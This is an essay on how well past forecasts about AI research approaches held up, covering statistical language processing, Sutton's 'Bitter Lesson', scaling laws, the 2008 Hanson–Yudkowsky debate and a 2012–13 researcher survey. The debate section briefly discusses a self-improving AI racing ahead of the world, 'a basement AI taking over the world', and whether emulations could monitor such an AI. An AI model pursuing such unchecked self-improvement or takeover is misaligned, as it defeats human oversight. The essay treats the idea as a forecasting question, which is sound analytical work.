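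Most specialists disliked the statistical approach to language. Ney (2012), in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP*, recalls that they accepted the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1969 verdict that the probability of a sentence was an "entirely useless" notion. An anonymous reviewer of *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988) wrote that everyone had recognised the approach as mistaken by 1950, and that "the crude force of computers is not science". The COLING conference published the paper anyway. The wording of the review comes from Jelinek's 2009 speech, as reported in a blog post, *crude force of computers is not science* (2010).

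The reviewer's history was a poor guide because the 1950 verdict came before any computer could test the idea. By Moravec's figures, a given sum bought a million times more computing in 1980 than in 1940. A base rate from a period without the necessary resources is weak evidence of what will happen once they exist.

By 1992, before anyone had delivered high-quality statistical translation, many supporters of hand-written rules had begun calling themselves empiricists. In *Stone Soup and the French Room*, Wilks (1994) thought IBM's approach had done better than many sceptics expected, but found that it still hadn't equalled SYSTRAN, an established translation program.

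Shared tests were probably a major reason people were persuaded. When DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, resumed funding language research in the mid-1980s, it required teams to pursue common goals using the same data and precise measures of success, as the IT History Society's *Frederick Jelinek* describes. Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, ranks Jelinek's part in establishing this kind of competition above his technical inventions. The shared tests largely addressed Pierce's complaint about experiments, because anyone could now see whether a change to a program reduced its errors.

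A shared test is useful only if it is hard enough. The agency's earlier speech project, in the 1970s, was officially declared a success because it had met its goals. IBM's researchers measured the difficulty of its task using what they called perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a program has to choose between at each step. The agency's test language had a perplexity of 2, compared with about 7 for IBM's own artificial test language.

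The 2008 blog post *can be aptly compared with challenges* says that Pierce's translation committee predicted the future of language processing "exactly wrong", since statistical translation was by then arguably making the most remarkable progress. That criticism is fair for the longer term, but the committee had said there was no immediate prospect of good machine translation, which remained true for decades.

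Experts who accepted statistical methods disagreed about how far those methods would go. In *Speech recognition technology*, Levinson (1995) rejected colleagues' claims that steady improvement would bring speech recognition to human level, and called for a revolution in thinking. In 2016 Microsoft reported matching professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. Levinson could call Microsoft's use of neural networks the revolution he had wanted, but his opponents could reply that the field had kept learning from data and had only used more of it.

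In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), the linguist Kenneth Church took an outside view of the whole field. He described a swing between learning from data and reasoning from theory every couple of decades, and asked whether the 2010s would bring a return to theory. They brought deep learning instead. Church only posed a question, but the outcome shows that a pattern of three swings is weak evidence for a forecast.

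### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned episodes like these into a general forecast in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that researchers often try to build human knowledge into their programs, and that this always helps in the short term. Later, he argued, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that uses search and learning to take advantage of more computing power.

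His explanation is that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, computing gets so much cheaper that a method able to use the extra computation overtakes the hand-tuned one. He thought that the contents of minds were too complex to write down, and that researchers should therefore build in only methods for discovering them.

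Sutton's argument takes the outside view. His reference class is past contests between methods built on human knowledge and methods that relied on computation. His four cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where neural networks like the 2012 ImageNet winner had replaced hand-designed features. Computation won all four. Laplace's rule of succession, a rough way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives computation a 5 in 6 (83 per cent) chance of winning the next contest. But chess and Go are similar games, and deep learning won in both speech and vision, so the four cases are not fully independent. Counting them as two lowers the estimate to 3 in 4 (75 per cent).

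Neither calculation corrects for how Sutton chose his examples. Japan's Fifth Generation project belongs in any fair list of attempts to apply more computing power to a general method, and it failed to produce broad intelligence. Sutton could reply that its programs didn't learn and relied on knowledge that people had written down. That's a reasonable distinction, but a forecaster would then have to judge which general methods will keep improving with more computation, which the base rate doesn't show.

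The successes Sutton cites also relied less purely on general methods and computing power than he suggests. Deep Blue searched on an enormous scale, but Moravec reports that it also used special-purpose chess chips, a large database of openings and endgames, and scoring rules tuned with grandmasters. Sutton says that statistical methods won the speech competition of the 1970s, and Jelinek agrees that the best entry was Dragon, which used statistics. But histories usually credit another program, Harpy, with meeting the project's targets, and Jelinek classes Harpy with systems built on templates and hand-written rules.

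Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He pointed out that people had designed the shared weights in convolutional networks, and he thought training would take many orders of magnitude more computation without them. People also design each network and collect and label the data, so in his view human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places.

Researchers at Google tested something close to his first objection in 2020 by applying a transformer to images. They cut each image into patches and left the model to learn most of the spatial relations. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but with about 300 million training images it matched or beat them and took less computation to train. The result favours Sutton, who had listed convolution among the few built-in ideas that vision still needed.

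Brooks's broader objection, that the total cost of a solution should include electricity and human work, has lasted better, since machine learning still depends on a great deal of human work. He also warned that chips were improving more slowly, with the doubling time on a single chip stretching from one year towards twenty, which seriously challenged Sutton's reliance on ever cheaper computing. Developers responded by using far more chips and spending far more money. This kept the approach going but did not show that it would stay affordable.

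*Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, cites a study that found strong adherence to Sutton's principles in twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference. This finding mostly shows what researchers chose to work on. The article's other example is better evidence because it compares performance. In a range of reinforcement learning tasks, general techniques for stabilizing neural network training did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

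DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply. Sutton doesn't say. He also sets no deadline, so a hand-designed method that is ahead today never counts against his forecast, since computation may still overtake it.

### From a lesson to a formula

Between 2017 and 2020 a few researchers, several of them at OpenAI, made more specific claims. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, has said that in 2017 he wrote an internal document on the "big blob of compute", arguing that clever techniques matter much less than computation, the quantity and quality of data, long training and a goal that continues to reward improvement. He described it publicly only years later, so it deserves less weight than a dated publication. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, told a conference in 2014 that a very big network with a big dataset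 was guaranteed to succeed. In a 2018 talk he said that people should take near-term human-level AI seriously as a possibility.

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Amodei and Danny Hernandez calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. They warned against being confident that this growth would stop soon, but it did slow down. GPT-3 used at most about twice as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program near the top of their chart. At the old rate, it would have used several hundred times as much.

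The most precise forecast came from the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including Amodei, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many transformers of different sizes and measured the loss, which is a model's average surprise at the next piece of text. It is the logarithm of Jelinek's perplexity. With enough data and training, the loss followed a simple formula:

L(N) = (Nc/N)^0.076

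N is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, and Nc is a constant of about 88 trillion. Each tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of about 16 per cent. A loss of 3, for example, would fall to 2.52, and perplexity would fall from about 20 to about 12. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, times as many parameters.

The forecast was tested within months, when OpenAI reported that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, continued the trend over about a hundred times more computation with only small deviations. Few forecasts about an AI approach have been so exact or so quick to test. The forecast was an inside-view one by Kahneman and Lovallo's definition.

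The formula predicts a model's average loss but not its abilities. It gives an 18 per cent fall in loss between OpenAI's model with 13 billion parameters and GPT-3, while accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from under 10 per cent to about 80 per cent, which nobody could have predicted from the formula. It also doesn't show how low the loss must go for human-level intelligence, or whether any loss would be low enough. Kaplan and his co-authors wrote that the trend must eventually level off.

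In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen expected larger networks to learn more sophisticated behaviour without anyone designing it, as well as to predict text better on average. A model first reduces its loss by learning spelling and grammar. After that, fixing the remaining errors increasingly requires facts and reasoning. For example, to continue "the train left at 9:40 and took 35 minutes, so it arrived at", a model must either do the sum or guess. Later models broadly matched Branwen's forecast, but the argument gives no model size at which any particular ability should appear.

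### What changed after 2020

The formula applies when data isn't scarce. Developers also needed to know how to divide limited computing power between a larger network and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised them to use most of it for a larger network. With ten times the computation, they recommended a network about 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that Kaplan's team was wrong, and that model size and training data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in computing power. They thought the error came partly from using intermediate points of long training runs to estimate the results of shorter ones, which made the shorter runs look worse than they were.

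Hoffmann's team tested the advice with two models that used similar amounts of computation. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. Their fitted formula shows why:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

D is the number of tokens. Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited data adds about 0.25. For Chinchilla, the two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, which gives a lower total. No increase in size or data would reduce the 1.69.

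So the forecast that larger training runs would reduce loss was right, but the early recipe for those runs was wrong, and developers who followed it built networks that were too large for their data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by people, still lists the regularity of scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with real predictive value.

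Since 2024 developers have also relied much more on reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. The model attempts problems that a program can check, such as maths and coding problems, and training strengthens the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers also let models compute for longer before answering. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model, which used both methods, solved 74 per cent of the problems in a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12 per cent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83 per cent.

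Kaplan's formula has no term for either technique. Both fit Sutton's essay quite well, because he named learning and search as the two ways to use more computation, and trying many lines of reasoning is a kind of search. They also fit Brooks's objection, because people have to find or write many problems with checkable answers.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI hadn't published the figures. Epoch thought OpenAI could gain more at the time by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by training another very large one, and it expected training computation to rise again in later models.

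If the estimate is right, a forecaster who expected each better model to need a larger training run would have been wrong about GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on most tests. A forecaster who followed Sutton and predicted only that the winning methods would use computation effectively would have been less surprised, but could not have known in 2019 that reinforcement learning on language models would be one of those methods.

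## The 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In late 2008, four years before AlexNet, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could suddenly improve itself and leave the rest of the world behind. Events haven't settled that question, but there is now evidence on their disagreements about Cyc, brain emulation and how much computing power an intelligent machine would need. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with later material, including a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate.

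### Whether one AI could race ahead

Yudkowsky's argument began with an AI that could rewrite its own program. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. At 10 per cent, $100 pays $300 of interest over 30 years if the owner spends the interest, but grows to about $1,745 if she reinvests it. He expected the feedback in AI to be stronger still, because human researchers had already produced roughly exponential progress without their brains getting any better. He thought a single system would therefore jump far beyond human ability within weeks or hours, which he called "foom". The institute where he worked hoped to build such a system itself.

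Hanson agreed that machine intelligence could make the economy grow much faster, but he expected many AIs, their owners and their suppliers to share the gains. He saw a less than 1 per cent chance that one hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky would put the chance at more than 10 per cent.

This is why their forecasts about approaches mattered. If intelligence depends on a few deep insights and runs on modest hardware, a small team could get far ahead of everyone else. That is much less likely if intelligence requires an enormous amount of knowledge, a lot of hardware and thousands of small improvements.

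Hanson named two feasible routes to machine intelligence when he summarised what the two men agreed on. Programmers could code it by hand, using "a few big and lots of little insights", or engineers could emulate human brains. His wording left room for other routes, but he didn't mention the one developers have since taken, which is to have a large neural network learn most of its abilities from text.

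### Hanson's outside view and Yudkowsky's "weak inside view"

Hanson had explained his method that June in *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), where he quoted Kahneman and Lovallo's definitions. He used "singularity" to mean a sudden change to a much faster rate of growth. He complained that most writers on the subject imagined in detail how one might happen and forgot how quickly errors build up in such reasoning.

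Hanson looked at earlier jumps in the growth rate and counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From the statistics of these jumps, he concluded that another was perhaps overdue. The transition would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month.

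Hanson also noticed that with each new way of growing, the first adopters had gained a smaller advantage. Britain started the industrial revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson thought the advantage had shrunk partly because people had become better at sharing information and more dependent on each other. He therefore expected only moderate inequality from the next jump, and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

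Four cases can support only loose conclusions. The gaps between the jumps shrank from about 600 million years to 2 million and then to 10,000, a 200- to 300-fold reduction each time. Anyone extending this pattern would have expected the next jump by about 1850. Hanson's own statistics put it later, so his forecast depended heavily on which statistic he chose. Past growth rates also can't show whether programming or brain scanning will succeed first.

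During the debate Hanson added a case closer to AI. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart, who later invented the computer mouse, proposed that a team build computer tools and use them to build better ones. He foresaw much of modern computing, and in 1968 his team demonstrated video conferencing, email and linked documents. But the tools never made the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked why a small team of AIs improving themselves should do better. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had done too little to increase the team's ability to improve them.

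Yudkowsky described his method in the post "The Weak Inside View". He accepted the outside view for projects like Kahneman's textbook, where planners are too optimistic and there are many similar cases. He accepted detailed calculation where every part is predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket. He thought a machine more intelligent than people fit neither case, because it would change the causes that had produced the historical record. He proposed reasoning about those causes directly and drawing only rough conclusions, and only where the arguments heavily favored one side.

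His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend, so if minds a million times faster took over the design work, progress ought to speed up, even if nobody could say by how much.

The example is persuasive, but the method relies on the forecaster to judge when the arguments are lopsided, and people often find their own arguments overwhelming. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't think of a historical case in which this kind of reasoning had competed with simple extrapolation. Hanson had doubts about his own trend. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth jumps didn't continue, Hanson put the probability that it wouldn't at between a quarter and a half.

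In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky returned to the problem of choosing similar cases. One critic had grouped belief in a singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true, while Hanson's reference class made the next jump look due. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" because each side can choose a different class. Hanson replied that he had never claimed that one projection ended the argument. He thought the inside and outside views differed in degree, depending on how well tested a forecaster's general concepts were. This is looser than Kahneman and Lovallo's definition, but it fits his approach in the debate, where he relied mostly on concepts from research on economic growth.

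### Five forecasts with a fairly clear result

In 2023, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn posted a retrospective, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, on the forum LessWrong. 1a3orn searched roughly 700 pages for forecasts, favoring those that the two men had repeated, and thought that five had a fairly clear result and three didn't.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
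| Which will come first, brain emulation or other AI? | Emulation, narrowly | Other AI | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Will AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI transfer to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on computing power or on algorithms? | Computing power, along with knowledge | Algorithms | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have built up? | Yes | Mostly not | Unclear |
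| Will simple designs work across many subjects? | No, according to Yudkowsky | Yes, by his later account | Unclear |
| Will AI come from a few big insights or many small ones? | Many small ones | A few big ones | Unclear |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, and that reasonable readers might call the result anything from a draw to a clear win for him. They would have to give Cyc a lot of weight to call it a draw.

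Hanson's lead depends on counting the two questions about sharing separately. 1a3orn acknowledged that they mirror each other, and if they count as one, each man wins two questions. Hanson is then ahead only if the question about computing power matters more than the one about Cyc, which is a reasonable judgement, but still a judgement.

### Cyc

Yudkowsky had called Eurisko, Lenat's earlier program, possibly the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and said that Lenat then "started wasting his life on Cyc". Hanson answered that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it, that programs learn slowly because they know so little. Hanson found this theory "quite plausible" and thought Cyc's stock of hand-coded facts was spectacular.

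Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before. He thought Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but the rest of its knowledge would be fake, because only the English labels had made it look like knowledge of the world. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, so it was a poor test of the knowledge that conversation requires.

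Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, but language models weaken the reason he gave. A developer represents each word or piece of a word by an arbitrary number, and the model learns from how those numbers occur together. If the developer shuffled which number stood for which word before training, the model would learn just as well. Relations between symbols can apparently carry a great deal of usable knowledge, but Cyc had far fewer of them than a language model learns from.

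Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's mind is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already did many things chimpanzees couldn't, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from. Later developments supported this answer better than they supported his praise of Cyc, since language models could answer such questions before they could do much else.

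Hanson's one checkable prediction about Cyc was that if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, because no other source came close to its size, scope and integration. Knowing a lot did turn out to matter, so Hanson was partly right about what AI lacked, but he was wrong about the source, because developers got the knowledge from the web. By 2011 he had conceded that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

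### Brain emulation or other AI first

Hanson thought emulation would come first because "reasonable trend projections" put it two to six decades away, while most of the older AI researchers he knew thought success with hand-coded AI was many decades off. Emulation was also central to his picture of the future. He wondered whether emulated people, running faster than biological ones, could monitor a self-improving AI. Some of the researchers surveyed a few years later also took emulation seriously.

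Hanson's window for emulation ran from 2028 to 2068, so his date hasn't failed yet, but his forecast that emulation would come first looks poor. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram is also only the first step, because a simulation needs to reproduce how each connection behaves. Language models already do many kinds of work that only people could do in 2008.

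This counts only slightly against Hanson because he called the disagreement modest. If he gave emulation a 60 per cent chance of coming first and Yudkowsky gave it 30 per cent (both figures are invented), another kind of AI coming first would favour Yudkowsky's view by 70 to 40, which is less than two to one.

Yudkowsky's forecast also needs qualifying, because he and Hanson were comparing emulation with hand-coded AI, and today's leading systems are neither. Language models learn by imitating an enormous amount of human writing. Someone who expected machine intelligence to come from copying people would have been less surprised by this than someone who expected it to come from a new theory of intelligence.

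Hanson's reasoning failed in two places. He relied on projections of scanning and computing trends, which are inside-view reasoning in Kahneman and Lovallo's sense and cannot show whether anyone will know how to turn a scan into a working simulation. He also took the older researchers' opinions at face value, although they were judging an approach that was about to change.

### Sharing between AIs

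Yudkowsky observed that someone writing a new AI program in 2008 could buy data for it but couldn't buy anything another program had learned. The designs presented at conferences on general AI were so different that he found it hard to imagine any two of them exchanging knowledge. He argued that even two AIs with the same design would form their own internal concepts after seeing an apple, so their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". On his account, most of a self-improving AI's gains would therefore not spread to other AIs.

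Hanson thought the variety in AI designs was temporary. New technologies usually start in many styles and then converge on one, as cars did after early experiments with steam. He expected AI designs to become more alike, which would make sharing easier.

AI designs did converge. Developers now use transformers for text, images and speech, and an improvement to the transformer often helps with all three. The design also spread from Google to OpenAI. Hanson clearly did better than Yudkowsky at predicting whether improvements would spread.

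Whether AIs can share what they have learned is harder to judge. 1a3orn sided with Hanson on this too, because developers routinely adapt networks trained for one purpose to another. They can attach a vision network to a language model, or combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights.

Several readers of the retrospective disagreed, and one would have given the point to Yudkowsky because developers mostly train new models from scratch. Others pointed out that averaging two networks' weights works only when the networks have a common origin. Suppose one network has a unit that responds to fur and another that responds to wheels, and a separately trained network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks work, but averaging their weights produces two units that each respond a little to both fur and wheels, and the merged network is worse than either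 original. If both networks began as copies of one partly trained network, units in the same position still respond to similar things, and averaging can succeed.

Yudkowsky's remark about the apple was therefore close to the truth for networks trained separately. Developers get round the problem by training one model on text that another has written, but this is closer to teaching than to copying knowledge directly. On a fair reading, Hanson's forecast did better on designs and improvements, and the two did about equally well on learned knowledge. In nearly all of these cases, though, people do the sharing, whereas the debate was about what AIs would do among themselves.

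### Computing power

In a comment on one of Hanson's posts, Yudkowsky considered Moravec's claim that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the brain. He thought Moravec had predicted the hardware well but had overestimated how much computing power intelligence required. He suspected that someone could build a mind roughly comparable to a human one on "a modern-day desktop computer, or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He added that this was "just a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it".

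A good desktop processor of 2008 could do at most about 100 billion simple calculations a second. That is a thousandth of Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain, so Yudkowsky was assuming that evolution had produced an extremely wasteful design. He argued that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second must take fewer than about a hundred sequential steps. The brain therefore has to compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once. He suspected that a well-designed program on a fast processor would not need to do so many things at once.

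Developers did the opposite and relied on graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel. GPT-3 passes each piece of text through 96 layers in turn, close to the brain's hundred steps, and does billions of multiplications along the way. Training it on a 2008 desktop would have taken nearly 100,000 years.

None of this strictly refutes Yudkowsky, because he said such a mind was possible, not that anyone would soon build it. Some readers also defended him by pointing out that although training a model takes an enormous amount of computation, a laptop can run a small one, so thinking may take little computation once someone has found the right program. Models small enough for a laptop have since surpassed GPT-3, which slightly supports this defence. 1a3orn replied that Yudkowsky had meant a human-level mind that could go on learning, and that a fixed, less capable model on much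 newer hardware was poor evidence for his claim.

Yudkowsky made a related claim that has since been better tested. He thought hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that people had incredibly fast computers they didn't know how to use for thinking. Over the following decade, researchers made networks larger and trained them for longer, and kept getting better results. Adding hardware would have achieved little if theory had been the only shortage.

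Hanson said less about computing power in 2008. His clearest statement on it came in 2011, when he wrote that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously". AlexNet closely fitted this description a year later, because it ran decades-old methods, backpropagation and convolution, on cheap graphics processors.

The transformer is harder to credit to computing power alone. One reader guessed that sending modern research papers back to 2008 would speed up progress more than sending modern chips. This is a fair challenge, but people in 2008 who had the papers would still have needed far more hardware than Yudkowsky thought necessary, so his estimate would still look wrong.

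### The items in dispute

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that he had come off better than Hanson, and that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own was. In his account, Hanson thought developers would have to train separate systems for separate subjects, which would have ruled out anything like GPT-3. Yudkowsky recalled arguing that people can design cars without having a part of the brain for car design. 1a3orn searched the collected debate for that example and couldn't find it.

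Some of what he did write in 2008 is better evidence for his claim. He argued that it would be hard to build an AI that did biology research about as well as a person without also making it able to learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could do only biology research to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs. Hanson doubted that a single measure of "smarts" could summarise most of what different AIs could do. Language models are evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because the same model writes programs, translates and answers medical questions, and models that do better on one kind of test tend to do better on others. Specialised programs have also done important work in biology, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but they don't do a biologist's whole job.

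Some readers go further and say that Hanson's view implied deep learning couldn't work at all. They take his enthusiasm for Cyc as a sign that he expected intelligence to require a lot of separate engineering for each skill. This is the most serious objection to 1a3orn's verdict, because if it is right, Hanson should lose credit for the most important development in the period, whatever he said about hardware. But Hanson also stressed the importance of a large stock of knowledge, and he never said that a general method couldn't acquire one. It seems fairest to say that he would have been surprised by how simple the successful method was.

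Yudkowsky's best evidence on the value of human knowledge is AlphaGo Zero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Hanson called this very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could make quick progress that way. 1a3orn countered that later programs for the more complicated video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 had needed human data to get started. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program but not of OpenAI's Dota program, which learned by playing against itself, though people had designed its rewards in detail. Language models are stronger evidence for Hanson, because developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

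The dispute over insights depends on what counts as one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as the product of many small improvements, which seems to fit Hanson's view. But one could also describe its development as one important design, the transformer, followed by more computing power and careful engineering.

### What Yudkowsky expected of neural networks

Before 2012, Yudkowsky wrote about neural networks several times, usually with scorn. In blog posts and comments from around 2007 and 2008, he mocked people outside the field who kept presenting them as a brilliant new idea, and pointed out that three decades of this had produced no general intelligence. He said he was "no fan of neurons" and wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembled biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He also wrote that brains might work well because of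 their long evolution, not because they are made of neurons.

During the debate he also asked, "Who's going to trust a giant messy undocumented neural network". He was talking about emulated people, who he thought would lose out to the kind of AI he had in mind, which would have a cleaner design. Hundreds of millions of people now use giant neural networks that nobody can fully explain.

Yudkowsky's defenders read these passages as making fun of people who chose sides by slogan without examining how a method worked. In one of the same posts, he praised a robot that ran on a network of about twenty neurons, each of which its builders understood. His defenders add that he never said neural networks couldn't work, and that the networks of 2007 needed several further ideas before they led to modern systems. In a 2008 book chapter, he acknowledged that neural networks had grown more powerful over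 decades, but objected to them on safety grounds because nobody could see how a network reached its decisions.

One defender suggested that even if Yudkowsky had foreseen the success of neural networks, he would have kept it out of his public writing to avoid encouraging a dangerous technology. A critic replied that he could have said nothing. He could also have published his prediction in scrambled form so that he could later prove he had made it.

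The critic has the stronger argument. Someone who expected neural networks to fail would have been more likely to write what Yudkowsky wrote than someone who expected them to succeed. Yudkowsky's defender eventually agreed that the passages count against Yudkowsky's judgement of which research would work, though not necessarily against his judgement of which would be safe. Nobody seems to have built anything significant on Yudkowsky's own published design for general AI. His safety objection has held up much better, since researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside a large network.

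### How the two views performed

1a3orn took the outcome as support for Hanson's rule that forecasters should rely on general concepts that have already predicted something correctly. The best evidence for the rule is Hanson's forecast about shared designs. He knew less than Yudkowsky about AI programs, but he knew how other technologies had developed. Yudkowsky's forecasts about sharing and computing power mostly failed. They came from his own theory of intelligence, which he had fitted to human evolution and the state of AI in 2008.

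But Hanson, the outside view's main advocate, did not follow his rule when he praised Cyc. He judged it by Lenat's theory of what AI lacked, which is inside-view reasoning. An outside view would have served him better, because Cyc had been running for 24 years and had repeatedly missed its own targets. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc after examining how it worked, which was the clearest success for the inside view in this debate.

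The debate can't settle whether the outside view or the inside view is better in general, because it produced only about five usable forecasts, some of which overlap, and both men mixed the two kinds of reasoning. It does suggest that Yudkowsky's technical reasoning was more reliable when he explained why a program he could inspect, such as Cyc, fell short than when he estimated what a program nobody could inspect yet, such as an efficient mind running on a desktop, would need.

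Neither man proposed neural networks as the likely route to general AI. Yudkowsky had considered them and was unimpressed. Hanson correctly expected AI designs to converge, but he could not have worked out from the history of other technologies which design would win.

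## What surveyed researchers expected, 2012–13 and 2025

Four years after Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate, in which each argued from his own theory, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put a similar question to a much larger group. Their survey, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to developing it, and respondents could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked.

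Surveys of AI researchers more often ask when such machines will arrive. In *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) knew of 19 surveys, going back to 1972, that had asked for a date. Müller and Bostrom's question about approaches is also useful because they began collecting answers just after the ImageNet result of 2012.

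### Who answered Müller and Bostrom

| Group | When asked | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| People at a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 |
| People at two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 |

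In total, 170 of the 549 people replied. Two-thirds of the replies came from the conference groups, whose members knew Müller and Bostrom as organisers or hosts, including 72 from the Oxford group. The Oxford group's members wanted the field to return to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines with intelligence as broad as a person's, while most AI researchers worked on narrower problems.

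Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote in Thessaloniki, refused to take part. He told Müller and Bostrom that talk of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". They worried that other sceptics had stayed away too, so they wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't replied. Only three answered, too few to show whether this had happened.

### What they ticked

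| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that join modules for memory, planning and so on) | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain (computational neuroscience) | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems (machines that learn by acting in the world through a body) | 34.9% |
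| Some method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
| Some other method that at least one researcher already knows | 23.7% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Nothing will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Swarm intelligence (many simple agents solving a problem together) | 13.6% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |
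| Bayesian nets (Pearl's method of reasoning with probabilities) | 2.6% |

Each of these percentages matches a whole number of people out of 169, except the figure for Bayesian nets, which may be a misprint.

The respondents did fairly well in choosing between neural networks and logic, since 67 ticked neural networks and 36 ticked logic-based systems. But 102 did not tick neural networks, and cognitive science and integrated architectures each got more ticks. Developers of language models have borrowed little from either.

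A rough calculation shows how slight the preference for neural networks was. Leave out the three options that name no method. The other 14 add up to 399.5 percentage points, so the average respondent ticked about four of them. Neural networks received

39.6 ÷ 399.5 = 9.9 per cent

of these ticks. If the ticks had been spread evenly, each option would have received 1 ÷ 14, or 7.1 per cent. Deep learning also depended on fast hardware and large datasets, so it is fair to count those two as well. Together the three options received 112.4 ÷ 399.5 = 28.1 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent for any three options under an even spread. If these shares were probabilities, they would favour what happened over a blind guess by only about 1.4 to 1 for neural networks, and 1.3 to 1 for all three.

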